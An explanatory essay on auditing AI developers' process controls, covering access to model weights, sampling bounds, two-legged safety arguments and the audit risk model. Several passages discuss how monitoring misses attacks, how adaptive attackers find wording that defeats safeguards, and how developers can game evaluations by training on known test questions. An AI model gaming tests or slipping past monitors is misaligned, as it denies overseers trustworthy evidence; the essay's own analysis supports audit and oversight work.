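# Process controls as audit evidence in AI development: data collection, access, logging and abuse monitoring

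## What a process control is and how an auditor tests one

In an audit, someone systematically gathers evidence about an organisation, compares it with a standard set beforehand, and reports the result to interested parties. Auditors examine company accounts this way every year, and the practice has spread to health, education and public administration. AI auditing is newer; Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, trace it back to a 2014 article on auditing algorithms. An AI developer's own audit staff conduct internal audits, and outsiders conduct external ones. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, observe that the public tends to doubt the independence of internal audits, partly because companies rarely share the results.

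An audit produces assurance, an evidence-backed conclusion that people other than the developer can rely on. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses the internal audit profession's definition of assurance, under which the conclusion is about an organisation's governance, risk management and controls.

A single rule is enough to show what this involves. A trained AI model is at bottom a very large file of numbers, the weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model and can run it without the developer's safeguards. Suppose a developer therefore requires two people to approve every grant of access to the weights. The rule is a process control, meaning a procedure or technical safeguard by which a developer keeps a risk down. (The phrase has nothing to do with "AI control", a research field that studies how to contain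 models that might act against their developers.)

An outsider who wants to know whether the weights are safe can examine how the approval rule works in practice by reading the approval records, questioning the approvers and repeating some of their checks. Such records, observations and repeated checks are process evidence. The outsider can also hire skilled intruders to try to steal the weights. This is outcome testing, which covers any test of what a model or system does, from asking a model dangerous questions to measuring real-world results. The choice of test matters because an evaluator who examines only a model's answers learns nothing about who can copy its weights.

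A developer's main process controls cover data collection, access to its models, logging and abuse monitoring, and they operate at different points in a model's life. Data collection controls apply during development, when staff gather and filter text, images and code before and during training. By release, those choices have already shaped the model, though a company that trains later models on its customers' conversations has to keep the control running. Access control begins when the developer first saves a copy of the weights, partway through training, and lasts as long as any copy exists. Logging runs through both development and use.

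Abuse monitoring means watching for prohibited or harmful use of a model and acting on it. It has to start before release, because staff, contracted testers and early customers work with a model before the public does. Gomez and colleagues count internal misuse, theft and harmful actions by the system itself among the dangers of an unreleased model, and they note that external assurance has so far largely omitted this period.

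Gomez and colleagues expect the mature methods of IT and cybersecurity audit to transfer well to the systems around an AI model. The standards for financial auditors describe the general steps of testing a control in some detail. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, issues these standards, and its central text on controls is *AS 2201*. Many other countries use or adapt the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). British auditors, for instance, plan their tests under *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022), issued by the national regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). The procedure below follows these texts, with grants of access in place of invoices.

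### The claim, the risk and the control

An auditor needs a claim that evidence could contradict. "We keep our weights secure" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be "Between 1 January and 31 December, two authorised people approved every grant of access to the weights before it took effect." This specifies a period, a set of cases, the people whose approval counts and the order of events, and the auditor can check each of them. Financial auditors break claims down in a similar way, into what they call assertions. Two on the PCAOB's list closely fit this example: occurrence (the recorded approvals took place) and completeness (no grant is missing from the record).

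The auditor next identifies the risk, and the PCAOB suggests doing so by asking "what could go wrong?" An employee might copy the weights to sell them, an intruder might take over an employee's account, or an administrator in a hurry might grant access and mean to do the paperwork later. In the specimen risk register that Gomez and colleagues drew up for an AI developer, theft of the weights by a state scores 15, the same as the worst misuse of the model by outsiders, while unauthorised internal use of an unreleased model scores 8. These scores are only illustrative, but an auditor can use ratings like them to decide how much evidence is enough. Under AS 2201, the risk attached to a control consists of the risk that the control does not work and the risk that a serious weakness follows if it does not. The auditor has to collect more evidence as either rises.

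The auditor then chooses which controls to test and need not test them all. Testing two that do the same job is usually unnecessary, unless the duplication is itself one of the developer's aims. The chosen controls must address the risk, alone or together. The two-person rule guards against a thief acting alone or using one stolen account. It does little against two colleagues acting together, and nothing against an intruder who breaks into the storage servers without asking for approval, so an auditor concerned with theft in general has to look at other controls too. The rule also depends on other controls, such as the login system that verifies an approver's identity. The FRC's text calls these indirect controls and requires the auditor to decide whether they need separate evidence.

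### Design effectiveness and the walkthrough

Before testing whether people follow a rule, the auditor assesses its design effectiveness, which is whether it would meet its aim if competent people with the proper authority carried it out as written. For example, a rule requiring two people to approve access to a model's weights may leave out the backups. It may let the person who wants access be one of the approvers, or let a manager and a direct subordinate approve together. It may also leave in force access granted before the rule existed. An auditor who finds a gap of this kind has little reason to go on to sampling. Under FRC guidance, auditors test a control's operation only if they already consider its design suitable.

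The usual method is a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one real case from beginning to end, using the same documents and software as the staff. For the two-person rule, the auditor starts with an engineer's request, finds the ticket, checks how the system chose or notified the approvers, reads the information they saw when they approved it, and ends at the storage system, where the new permission appears. At each important step, the auditor asks the people involved what the procedure requires of them. The PCAOB wants these questions to go beyond the case being followed. For example, if the auditor asks what happens when an approver is on holiday, an engineer may mention that the on-call administrator can grant access alone, which is a second route to the weights that the written policy omits.

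A walkthrough combines interviews, observation, document review and sometimes a repeat of the control, and the PCAOB regards it as ordinarily sufficient for judging a control's design. It is weaker evidence that the control works in practice, because it follows only one case, which the auditor or the developer may have chosen because it was tidy.

### Operating effectiveness and the ranking of evidence

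To test operating effectiveness, an auditor checks whether people carried out the control consistently over a stated period. Even a well-designed control may not be carried out. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax. The company had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, but investigators later found that it had left known software flaws unpatched. The auditor has to learn how staff applied the control at the relevant times, how consistently they applied it, and who or what applied it. The period matters as much as the number of cases. Anyone who wants to rely on a control for a whole year needs evidence from across that year, and if the developer replaced the control in June, the old and new versions each need their own test.

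The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily give that a control is operating. The table applies this ranking to the two-person rule, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry (interview) | Asks approvers and administrators how they handle requests | People may misremember, or describe the policy instead of the practice |
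| Observation | Watches staff process a request | Covers one moment, and people take more care when someone is watching |
| Inspection of documents | Reads tickets, approval records and permission histories | A record of two approvals does not prove that two people considered the request |
| Re-performance | Carries out the check independently, from the original request to the permission | Slow, and only as good as the underlying data |

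The American and British texts agree that inquiry alone is never enough to support a conclusion that a control works. Watching a control ranks below reading records of it because an auditor can watch on only a few afternoons, whereas the records cover the whole period, including weeks when no auditor was present. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, adds that observing people may change how they perform the procedure.

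Re-performance gives the strongest evidence because the auditor doesn't have to rely on the developer's word that the check was done properly. For a sampled access grant, the auditor would take the original request, look up who held approval rights on that date, confirm that two of those people approved it, and compare the times of their approvals with when the permission took effect. A ticket can list two approvers and still fail, for example because one had left the team a month earlier.

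The source of a document also affects its reliability. Under AS 1105, evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else, and evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. A permission history that the auditor exports from the storage system is therefore more reliable than a spreadsheet the security team prepared for the audit. The PCAOB states that collecting more evidence of the same poor kind cannot compensate for its quality, so an auditor cannot make up for the weakness of interviews by interviewing twenty approvers.

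If software refuses any grant until two authorised accounts have approved it, a properly functioning program will refuse every request with only one approval, so testing a large sample adds little. The FRC's guidance accepts this reasoning for automated controls. The auditor can establish once that the program works, say by submitting a request with one approval and seeing it fail, and then check whether anyone altered the program or its settings during the period. The audit then depends mainly on the control over changes to the approval software, because an administrator who can switch the check off for ten minutes can bypass it, however many correct refusals the auditor has seen.

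### Checking that the population is complete

When people rather than software apply a control, or when the software allows overrides, the auditor usually tests a sample of cases. Before sampling, the auditor must establish that the population, meaning the set of all cases in the period, is complete. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on sampling, illustrates why with the example of transactions missing from a company's books. An auditor cannot find them by sampling the recorded transactions, and must instead sample from a source in which the missing ones would appear, such as shipping documents when the concern is unrecorded sales.

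The same problem arises in testing the two-person rule. The auditor starts with the storage system's own record of every permission added during the year and looks for the ticket that matches each one. An auditor who started with the tickets could read all of them, find two approvals on each, and still miss an administrator who gave a friend access directly, because that access left no ticket. A list of current permissions is also insufficient, because it omits access that somebody granted in March and withdrew in April.

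An auditor who uses the storage system's record needs to know whether it is reliable. AS 1105 requires an auditor who uses information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls over them. The FRC's version of ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, has a similar requirement. For access to weights, the auditor needs to establish whether the record covers every place where a copy is stored, including backups and rented cloud servers, and whether the administrators whose grants it lists can also delete entries from it. It also matters whether the auditor ran the export or received it from someone else. If the record falls short on these points, calculations based on a sample from it are unreliable.

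### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the population is sound and the auditor picks some grants at random. A case in which staff did not carry out the control as required is an exception (the PCAOB calls this a "deviation"). If the sample contains no exceptions, how many could there be among the cases the auditor did not examine?

Let *p* be the true exception rate, the share of all grants in the population that broke the rule. A grant picked at random complies with probability 1 − *p*. If the auditor picks *n* grants independently, the probability that every one of them complies is

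(1 − *p*)^*n*

This number shrinks as *p* grows, because a population with many bad grants is unlikely to yield a clean sample. The auditor now looks for the value of *p* at which a clean sample becomes too unlikely to take seriously. With a confidence level *c*, "too unlikely" means a probability below 1 − *c*, so the borderline case satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − *c*

Taking the *n*th root of both sides and rearranging gives

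*p* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were above this value, the probability of a clean sample would be less than 1 − *c*. The auditor can therefore rule out higher rates with confidence *c*, but lower rates remain possible.

At 95% confidence, 1 − *c* is 0.05. For 25 cases, the 25th root of 0.05 is about 0.887, and the bound is about 11.3%. For 59 cases the root is about 0.950 and the bound falls to just under 5%. Beyond that, progress becomes expensive:

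| Random cases examined, no exceptions | Upper bound on the exception rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The bound is approximately 3 divided by *n*, so the auditor has to examine about ten times as many cases to cut it to a tenth.

The bound means that a population with 11.3% faulty grants would still produce a clean sample of 25 one time in twenty. The best single estimate of the fault rate from such a sample is zero. The formula assumes that the auditor selects grants at random from the whole population. If the auditor instead picks grants that look suspicious, which is often sensible, the result may be more revealing, but under AS 1105 it cannot be projected to the rest of the population. Population size has almost no effect on the bound unless the population is very small, in which case the true bound is somewhat tighter than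 the formula gives.

The PCAOB's illustration agrees with the calculation. If an auditor can tolerate an exception rate of 5% and finds no exceptions in 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. With two or more exceptions, the auditor may conclude the opposite. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 60 would contain two exceptions or fewer about 42% of the time, so finding two exceptions can hardly rule that rate out. Auditors may use judgement instead of statistics, and many do, but under AS 2315 a sample chosen by judgement should be roughly as large as an efficient statistical one.

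The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or possibly less for an auditor who wants to rely heavily on a control, and 10% or more for one who also relies on other tests. These figures are for bookkeeping, where they make sense. An invoice without a second signature is usually a genuine invoice for goods that somebody ordered, which is why AS 2315 says to expect wrong entries in the accounts less often than lapses in the control. When a payment is wrong, the loss is generally limited to the amount on the invoice. Other checks may catch the error, and the company can ask for its money back.

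Little of this applies to model weights. One person with improper access can copy the entire model, and nobody can recall a copied file, so the loss does not grow in proportion to the number of faulty grants. The auditor also cannot assume that control lapses and actual harm coincide only by chance. Although most missing approvals will be clerical slips here too, a thief looks for the route where nobody asks for a second approval.

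Suppose the developer made 400 grants in the year. By the exact calculation for a population of that size, a clean sample of 25 cannot rule out as many as 43 improper grants at 95% confidence, and a clean sample of 59 cannot rule out 18. To have a 95% chance of catching a single improper grant, an auditor would have to examine 380 of the 400.

At that point sampling no longer serves a purpose, and the standards allow a full examination instead. AS 2315 lets an auditor accept some uncertainty if the cost of examining all the data justifies it, given the consequences of a wrong conclusion. Otherwise, the auditor must examine all the data. AS 1105 provides for a full examination when the population is a small number of large-value items, when other methods cannot settle a significant risk, or when a computer can run the procedure across the whole population. Access to weights plausibly meets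 all three conditions. The records are digital, and a short script can match 400 permissions with 400 tickets. Testing only 25 or 60 cases is therefore a poor method for this control, even if it is usual in financial audits.

Examining every item removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but not what the PCAOB calls nonsampling risk. The auditor may still use the wrong procedure, overlook a fault visible in the records, or work from an incomplete list.

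### Exceptions and the conclusion

The PCAOB accepts that a control can have some exceptions and still be effective, because no internal control offers absolute assurance. The auditor therefore has to find out what caused each exception. Four missing approvals from one week in August, when an approver was ill and nobody had named a deputy, point to a gap that the developer can close. Four that all trace back to the same administrator may be deliberate, and evidence of intent obliges the auditor to reconsider other parts of the audit as well. If the auditor cannot examine a sampled case, perhaps because the ticket is missing, AS 2315 ordinarily counts it as an exception, which prevents an organisation from improving its results by losing records.

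Under AS 2201, the severity of a deficiency depends on how likely the control is to fail and how much damage a failure could do, not on whether harm followed. If a person held improper access to a file for three months, that is a deficiency even if they never opened it. The auditor may then look for something that compensated for the deficiency. The FRC describes users who had unauthorised access to an application but could not reach or modify the logs that track access. The auditor can inspect those logs for evidence that they never entered the application. If the users could have edited the logs, the logs would not provide that assurance.

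An auditor's conclusion can give reasonable or limited assurance. An opinion on an AI developer's controls would fall under the international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial statements, of which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is one national edition. For reasonable assurance, as the accountancy firm MHA explains, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a material misstatement to an acceptably low level. This assurance is high but never absolute, and the opinion is usually worded positively, saying that in the auditor's opinion the control operated effectively throughout the year. Limited assurance rests on less work, or on narrower access to evidence, and the conclusion is usually worded negatively, saying that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the control had failed. Readers who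 skim may take these for the same statement, although an auditor could honestly sign the negative one after conducting a few interviews and reading a policy.

Gomez and colleagues see a place for limited assurance in AI, where a focused review within six to eight weeks may be more useful than a thorough one that finishes after the next model is out. Neither limited nor reasonable assurance corresponds to a percentage. The 95% in the sampling formula describes one test of one control, while reasonable assurance is a judgement about all the evidence, including how good the population was and whether the design made sense. Auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works, and this is intentional. If the company prevents an auditor from seeing what the work requires, the auditor may not simply report on the rest. In an audit under AS 2201,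 the auditor must then disclaim an opinion or withdraw.

Accountants have not settled how far an audit can rely on controls alone. Under the present ISA 330, an auditor who has found the controls excellent must still test each material class of transactions directly. These tests, called substantive procedures, are the nearest thing in accounting to outcome testing. The FRC's text also does not let auditors treat the absence of errors in the accounts as evidence that the controls work. In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, proposed changes to this part of the rules, and it is taking comments until 15 December (IAASB, 2026). Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027.

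The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter, summarises proposals that would remove the blanket requirement to perform substantive procedures. Auditors could then rely on tests of controls alone, but only where the underlying risk is neither significant nor towards the upper end of the scale and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. The risk of theft of a frontier model's weights seems unlikely to meet that condition.

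## What process evidence and outcome testing can each show

Auditors of AI developers have no rule like the one that binds financial auditors, so they have to decide for each claim whether to examine the process, test the outcome, or do both. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, found that some researchers on AI audits test what a system produces, others examine how the company manages quality, and the two groups seldom talk to each other. Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear power stations have argued over the same choice for more than thirty years and have done many of the relevant calculations.

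### Claims that testing a model cannot settle

Some claims are only about process. A developer may say that it deletes customers' conversations after 30 days, or that a safety committee met before each release. Nobody can check either claim by questioning the model, so an auditor has to read the deletion records and the committee's minutes.

Outcome tests also depend on process claims. An evaluator who finds that a model refuses dangerous requests needs to know that the public will get the same model, with the same filters and instructions around it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), an American report on how to show that software deserves trust, is sceptical of process as evidence of quality, but its committee accepted that any argument for trusting software has to appeal to process to show that the version tested is the version released. How a developer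 ran its own tests also matters, including how many attempts it allowed and which results it left out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, once worked entirely from documents about a developer's tests. Gomez and colleagues recount that OpenAI had tested whether hostile users could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b to dangerous levels of ability, and that METR reviewed the method and made recommendations without testing the model itself.

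*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests of models in isolation cannot support every safety claim, because a model can also do harm before its release. Evaluators can test an unreleased model, but a model in development may change faster than they can test it.

Test results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it and users change their habits. The threat can also change without any change to the model. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people used its model but still directed the operation closely. By November, it had reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Gomez and colleagues use this example to argue for revising audit plans more than once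 a year.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

The bound for a clean sample of approvals also applies to a clean run of tests. If a model gives no harmful answer in *n* tests, drawn at random from the requests it will receive in use, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million tests. Even at that rate, a service that answers 100 million requests a day would give 100 harmful answers daily.

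Any failure during testing increases the number of test cases needed to support a reliability claim. Daniel Jackson's *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* says that claiming at most one failure in a thousand, at 99% confidence, takes about 5,000 cases if none fails, but closer to 20,000 further cases without a failure after the tester has found ten bugs. Jackson thinks each bug found is evidence that more remain, so programmers are wrong to feel reassured, as they often do, when they find and fix bugs.

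Testing aircraft software for long enough to measure the reliability it needs is impractical. NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. They also considered fixing bugs as testing found them and extrapolating from the improvement, but in their examples, finding the last bug that mattered took tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

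AI evaluators have an advantage when tests are short. A language model answers a short question in seconds and can run in many copies, so three million such tests are feasible. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases, calculating that a system with rare inputs and very fast tests could reach their target in weeks. But if each test is a day's work by an AI agent, three million tests on 10,000 copies take 300 days. That is longer than the interval between major model releases, which Gomez and colleagues put at roughly 110 days.

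Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that faster computers had made very long test runs possible, and that confidence now depended more on whether the testing equipment and the test oracle, which decides whether a result is right, could be trusted. Checking three million answers from a language model also requires an oracle, which will usually be another program. If it misses one harmful answer in ten at random, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers rises by about a ninth. Running more tests will not reveal a kind of harm that the oracle never recognises.

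The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers do not choose their requests at random. Someone who finds wording that defeats a model's safeguards can reuse it and share it. That wording may never occur among ordinary requests, so millions of tests can pass without revealing it, even though it may work nearly every time. Evaluators therefore hire red-teamers to search for such failures. Finding one proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful search shows only that those particular people found nothing in the time they had, and the 3/*n* bound does not apply to it.

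### The argument in safety-critical software

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined whether a good process could make up for tests that nobody can run. They used Bayesian probability, in which an observer starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in.

They first took an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run without failure for a time *t*₀. The probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is then

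*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and the same chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing. An observer who is confident about a period much longer than the test must have been mostly confident before testing began.

Process evidence might justify such a belief. Suppose a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product every time in *n* earlier projects. Starting again from no opinion, the expected probability that it succeeds next time is

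(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If all ten past products were reliable enough, the probability that the next one will be is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it falls short. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, which software engineers have no way to measure, and that somebody has established that all ten products really were that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini then combined the two kinds of evidence, using the confidence gained from the process as the starting point for interpreting the tests. Confidence rose, but not dramatically, and it still fell short of what aircraft regulations required.

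DO-178B, then the standard for aircraft software, required stricter development practices where failure would have worse consequences. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased the position behind it: the probability of failure must be very low, nobody can prove that it is, and "some other, insufficient method of certification" is used instead. They were also astonished that engineers still could not agree on what can be claimed about a product that complies with IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems.

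McDermid had made a similar complaint in *Software Safety*, asking whether there was evidence that risk falls as a standard's levels of rigour rise, and setting out the advantages of evidence about the product itself. The National Research Council's committee agreed that better processes can lead to better software, but judged the correlation too weak to serve as evidence of dependability. Factories can judge a process by sampling what it makes because they make the same thing repeatedly, which software engineers rarely do. According to the committee, even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Jackson cites a radiation-therapy machine, certified by the US Food and Drug Administration, that gave patients in Panama fatal overdoses in 2001.

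Others were less pessimistic. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that in such cases merely following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce risk. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considered it infeasible to show a correlation between standards and accidents, and proposed judging a standard by how much uncertainty it removes. Littlewood and Strigini themselves objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can prove. The limit depends on the system and the testing budget.

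The critics showed that nobody had measured how much good process helps, and that without such a measurement a certificate of compliance cannot replace a failure rate. This does not mean that good process is useless. AI developers have even less history to draw on, because they have fewer products and their practices change from one product to the next.

### Arguments with two legs

If each kind of evidence is weak alone, an obvious remedy is to use both. Safety engineers call this a two-legged argument, because each leg is supposed to support the claim if the other fails. The safety case for the reactor shutdown computer at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, based one leg on the quality of the design process and the other on direct examination of the finished system.

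Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, asked how much a second leg adds. In their example, each leg rests on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and even if the assumption holds, the evidence leaves a 10% doubt. One leg alone then gives 81% confidence (0.9 × 0.9). Let *r* be the chance that both assumptions are false together. On the cautious view that two sound legs are worth no more than one, the remaining doubt is at most

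0.1 × (1 − *r*) + *r*

If the assumptions are independent, *r* is 0.01 and the second leg raises confidence from 81% to 89.1%. If *r* is 0.05, confidence rises only to 85.5%. If one assumption is false whenever the other is, *r* is 0.10 and the second leg does not raise confidence.

Independence is hard to achieve. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a study of physicists who, for more than a century, were too sure of their measurements of quantities such as the speed of light, although laboratories worldwide were checking one another. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines how the legs come to share a flaw. One leg was a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and the other was a long run of tests without failure. The proof is worthless if the specification is wrong, as are the tests if the oracle,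 which judges whether each result is correct, is wrong. Someone who misunderstood the requirements when writing the specification may well have made the same mistake when building the oracle. In a favourable example, either leg alone left a doubt of 0.12 and both together left 0.045.

Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which a successful proof reduced confidence in the claim. Confidence stood at 99.96% after 10,006 clean tests, then fell to 96.71% after the proof. Under the beliefs they had assumed, a program was more likely to pass against a faulty specification than against a correct one, so the pass increased doubt about the specification and, in turn, the oracle. They doubted that real experts would hold exactly these beliefs and took no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. Still, auditors are familiar with the pattern, since a department with a perfect record on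 a difficult task may be very good, or its checks may be incapable of finding a failure.

An AI developer can easily build the same flaw into its process controls and its outcome tests. Suppose one document defines which chemical knowledge counts as dangerous, but it leaves out a route to a poison. Staff use the document to filter the training data, and an auditor confirms that they applied it to every file. Evaluators use the same document to grade the model's answers, and they find nothing dangerous. Both checks pass even though the model can still explain the missing route. To make the two checks more independent, the evaluators would need a definition from somebody else.

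*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to an argument that a model will not enable serious cyberattacks. It predicts that high confidence will be very hard to reach, especially where a claim depends on judgements about the future. The argument holds only if all its claims are true, and confidence in such an argument falls quickly as claims are added. If ten independent claims are each held with 95% confidence, the probability that all are true is only about 60%. The paper suggests that several diverse lines of argument for the same conclusion might give more confidence. Littlewood and Wright's results suggest first checking what those lines have in common.

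### The audit risk model

Accountants have a formula for trading process evidence against direct testing, known as the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves something that is seriously wrong. Inherent risk is the chance that a serious problem would arise without controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. The auditor chooses a target for audit risk, estimates inherent and control risk, and works out how much testing is still needed.

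Suppose an evaluator wants an audit risk of 5% and regards a failure rate of 1% or more as serious. To be cautious, the evaluator sets inherent risk at 1, as if the model would certainly fail that often without safeguards. If the evaluator gives the controls no credit, control risk is also 1, so detection risk may be at most 0.05. By the sampling formula, ruling out a 1% failure rate at that level takes 299 failure-free tests. If the evaluator cuts control risk to 0.5 on the basis of a process audit, detection risk may rise to 0.10, and 230 such tests are enough.

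| Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 299 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 230 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 161 |
| 0.125 | 0.40 | 92 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 |

Each time control risk halves, the evaluator needs 69 fewer tests. For a tolerable rate of one in a million, a process audit that halves control risk removes about 690,000 of the three million tests, leaving the evaluator with 2.3 million to run. In the last row, the evaluator relies on the controls so heavily that no tests are needed.

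The 5% audit risk is the chance, before testing, that the audit will pass an unsafe model. The chance that a model is unsafe once it has passed can be higher. Of 100 models with a control risk of 0.5, 50 fail too often, and about five of those pass 230 tests by luck. If the other 50 all pass, 55 models pass in total, and about 9% of them are unsafe.

The larger difficulty is justifying the control risk of 0.5. No calculation turns a low rate of improper access grants into the chance that a model gives harmful answers more than 1% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method's record of success gives one half when there are no earlier projects to go on, so a control risk of 0.5 may simply reflect ignorance. The aviation standard that succeeded DO-178B, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development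 metrics because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". An auditor can still estimate control risk, but two competent auditors could differ by a factor of five without either making an arithmetical error.

Better estimates would not justify replacing tests with process evidence when an attacker can adapt. The 230 tests measure a fixed failure rate on typical requests, but the attacker keeps trying unusual ones until something works. Multiplying the risks is also valid only if controls and tests miss things independently, and an attacker looks for a request that gets past both. An evaluator who dropped 69 tests because the monitoring looked good might have dropped the ones that covered what the monitoring misses. For this kind of risk, process evidence is better used to decide where red-teamers should attack than to reduce the amount of red-teaming.

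### Model, system and governance

Process evidence ranges from log settings to board minutes. Gomez and colleagues divide audits of AI developers into three levels. A model-level audit examines a model's behaviour and is mostly outcome testing. A system-level audit examines the safeguards around the model, such as access controls, logs and monitoring. A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions and how. They rate each level as follows.

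| Level | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fast, as attack methods and models change | High: scarce specialists, secure access, repeated tests | Theft of the weights |
| System | At a medium rate | Medium: ordinary IT and security audit skills carry over | How dangerous the model is, and how often attacks on it succeed |
| Governance | Slowly | Low: mostly interviews, documents and walkthroughs | Whether the technical safeguards work |

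The ratings are the authors' judgement, and nobody has measured how quickly such findings go out of date. The rating for systems may be too generous, because an engineer can switch off a log in a minute. Brundage and colleagues list configuration changes among the things auditors should monitor continuously. Gomez and colleagues also favour continuous automated checks of systems, along with yearly audits of governance and more frequent audits of models where the stakes justify them.

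The results of a system-level audit can be mistaken for a measure of safety, but they don't show how often attacks on the model succeed. Suppose an auditor finds that monitoring catches 90% of successful attacks. If people make 10,000 attempts and 5% succeed, monitoring misses 50 of the 500 successes. If only 0.1% succeed, it misses one of ten. The audit result is 90% in both cases. An auditor can measure the success rate only by attacking the model itself, and that rate may change when somebody publishes a new trick.

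A governance audit is even further from the harm. Besides the Equifax breach, Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits of actual operations found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. An auditor who had read only the procedures would have had little to report. But a model-level audit cannot show whether anyone has the authority to stop a release when the results are bad, or whether they would use it. Gomez and colleagues recommend combining the levels so that a weakness at one might show up at another, though this has the highest total cost.

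### The case for putting outcomes first

A missing signature does not itself harm anyone, but a developer with immaculate records has still failed if its model helps a poisoner or is stolen. Jackson argues from this that a case for a system based on its developers' practices can be no stronger than the evidence that those practices work, and that for most practices there is little such evidence. Direct evidence about the system removes the need to show that the practices work. It should also cost less, because developers can concentrate on the properties that matter instead of applying every prescribed technique everywhere. Jackson reports that the security certification of Microsoft's operating systems cost more than Microsoft's own measures, and that Microsoft believed the certification was far less effective.

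Process evidence is also easy to stage, because the developer knows which records the auditor will ask for and can produce them whether or not they reflect how people work. Mökander draws on *The Audit Society* (1997), in which Michael Power described financial auditing as a "ritual of verification" that mainly provides comfort. Mökander notes that workplace and food safety audits can turn into box-ticking, which wastes money and may make accidents more likely by giving people a false sense of security. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing of AI companies, also list the "checkbox exercise" as a danger. Prescribed processes can also slow a field's progress. Jackson complains that certification standards impose the same, often outdated, techniques on everyone. AI developers change their methods much faster than standards bodies revise their standards.

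These are good reasons not to accept a process audit when a direct test is possible. If the claim is that a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, an evaluator should ask the model for that explanation, in as many ways as time allows, before reading any policy about refusals. If the model gives it, the claim is false, however good the records are.

Jackson and the National Research Council counted more than testing as direct evidence. Both held that tests alone cannot establish high dependability, and they expected analysis of the software, including mathematical proof where possible, to fill the gap. A proof needs an exact specification, and nobody has written one for a requirement such as "gives no useful help to a poisoner". Most of the direct evidence about an AI model therefore comes from tests, which are weakest at ruling out rare failures and failures that someone is trying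 to find. Developers can also manipulate test results by training a model on questions they know the evaluator will ask.

Theft of the weights is the hardest case for the outcome-first view, because nobody can reverse even a single theft and the thief may leave no sign of it. Hired intruders can test the defences, but their results show only what one team managed in a few weeks. Even if a developer could be sure it had gone five years without a theft, Littlewood and Strigini's formula implies that an observer with no other evidence should give even odds that the next five years will pass without one.

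## Auditing how training data is collected and filtered

An auditor can learn little from a finished model about where its training data came from. A model could discuss a book whether the developer bought it, downloaded it from a pirate site or collected long extracts from reviews. Auditors of data collection therefore work mainly from provenance records, which show where data came from, on what terms the developer obtained it, and what staff did to it afterwards.

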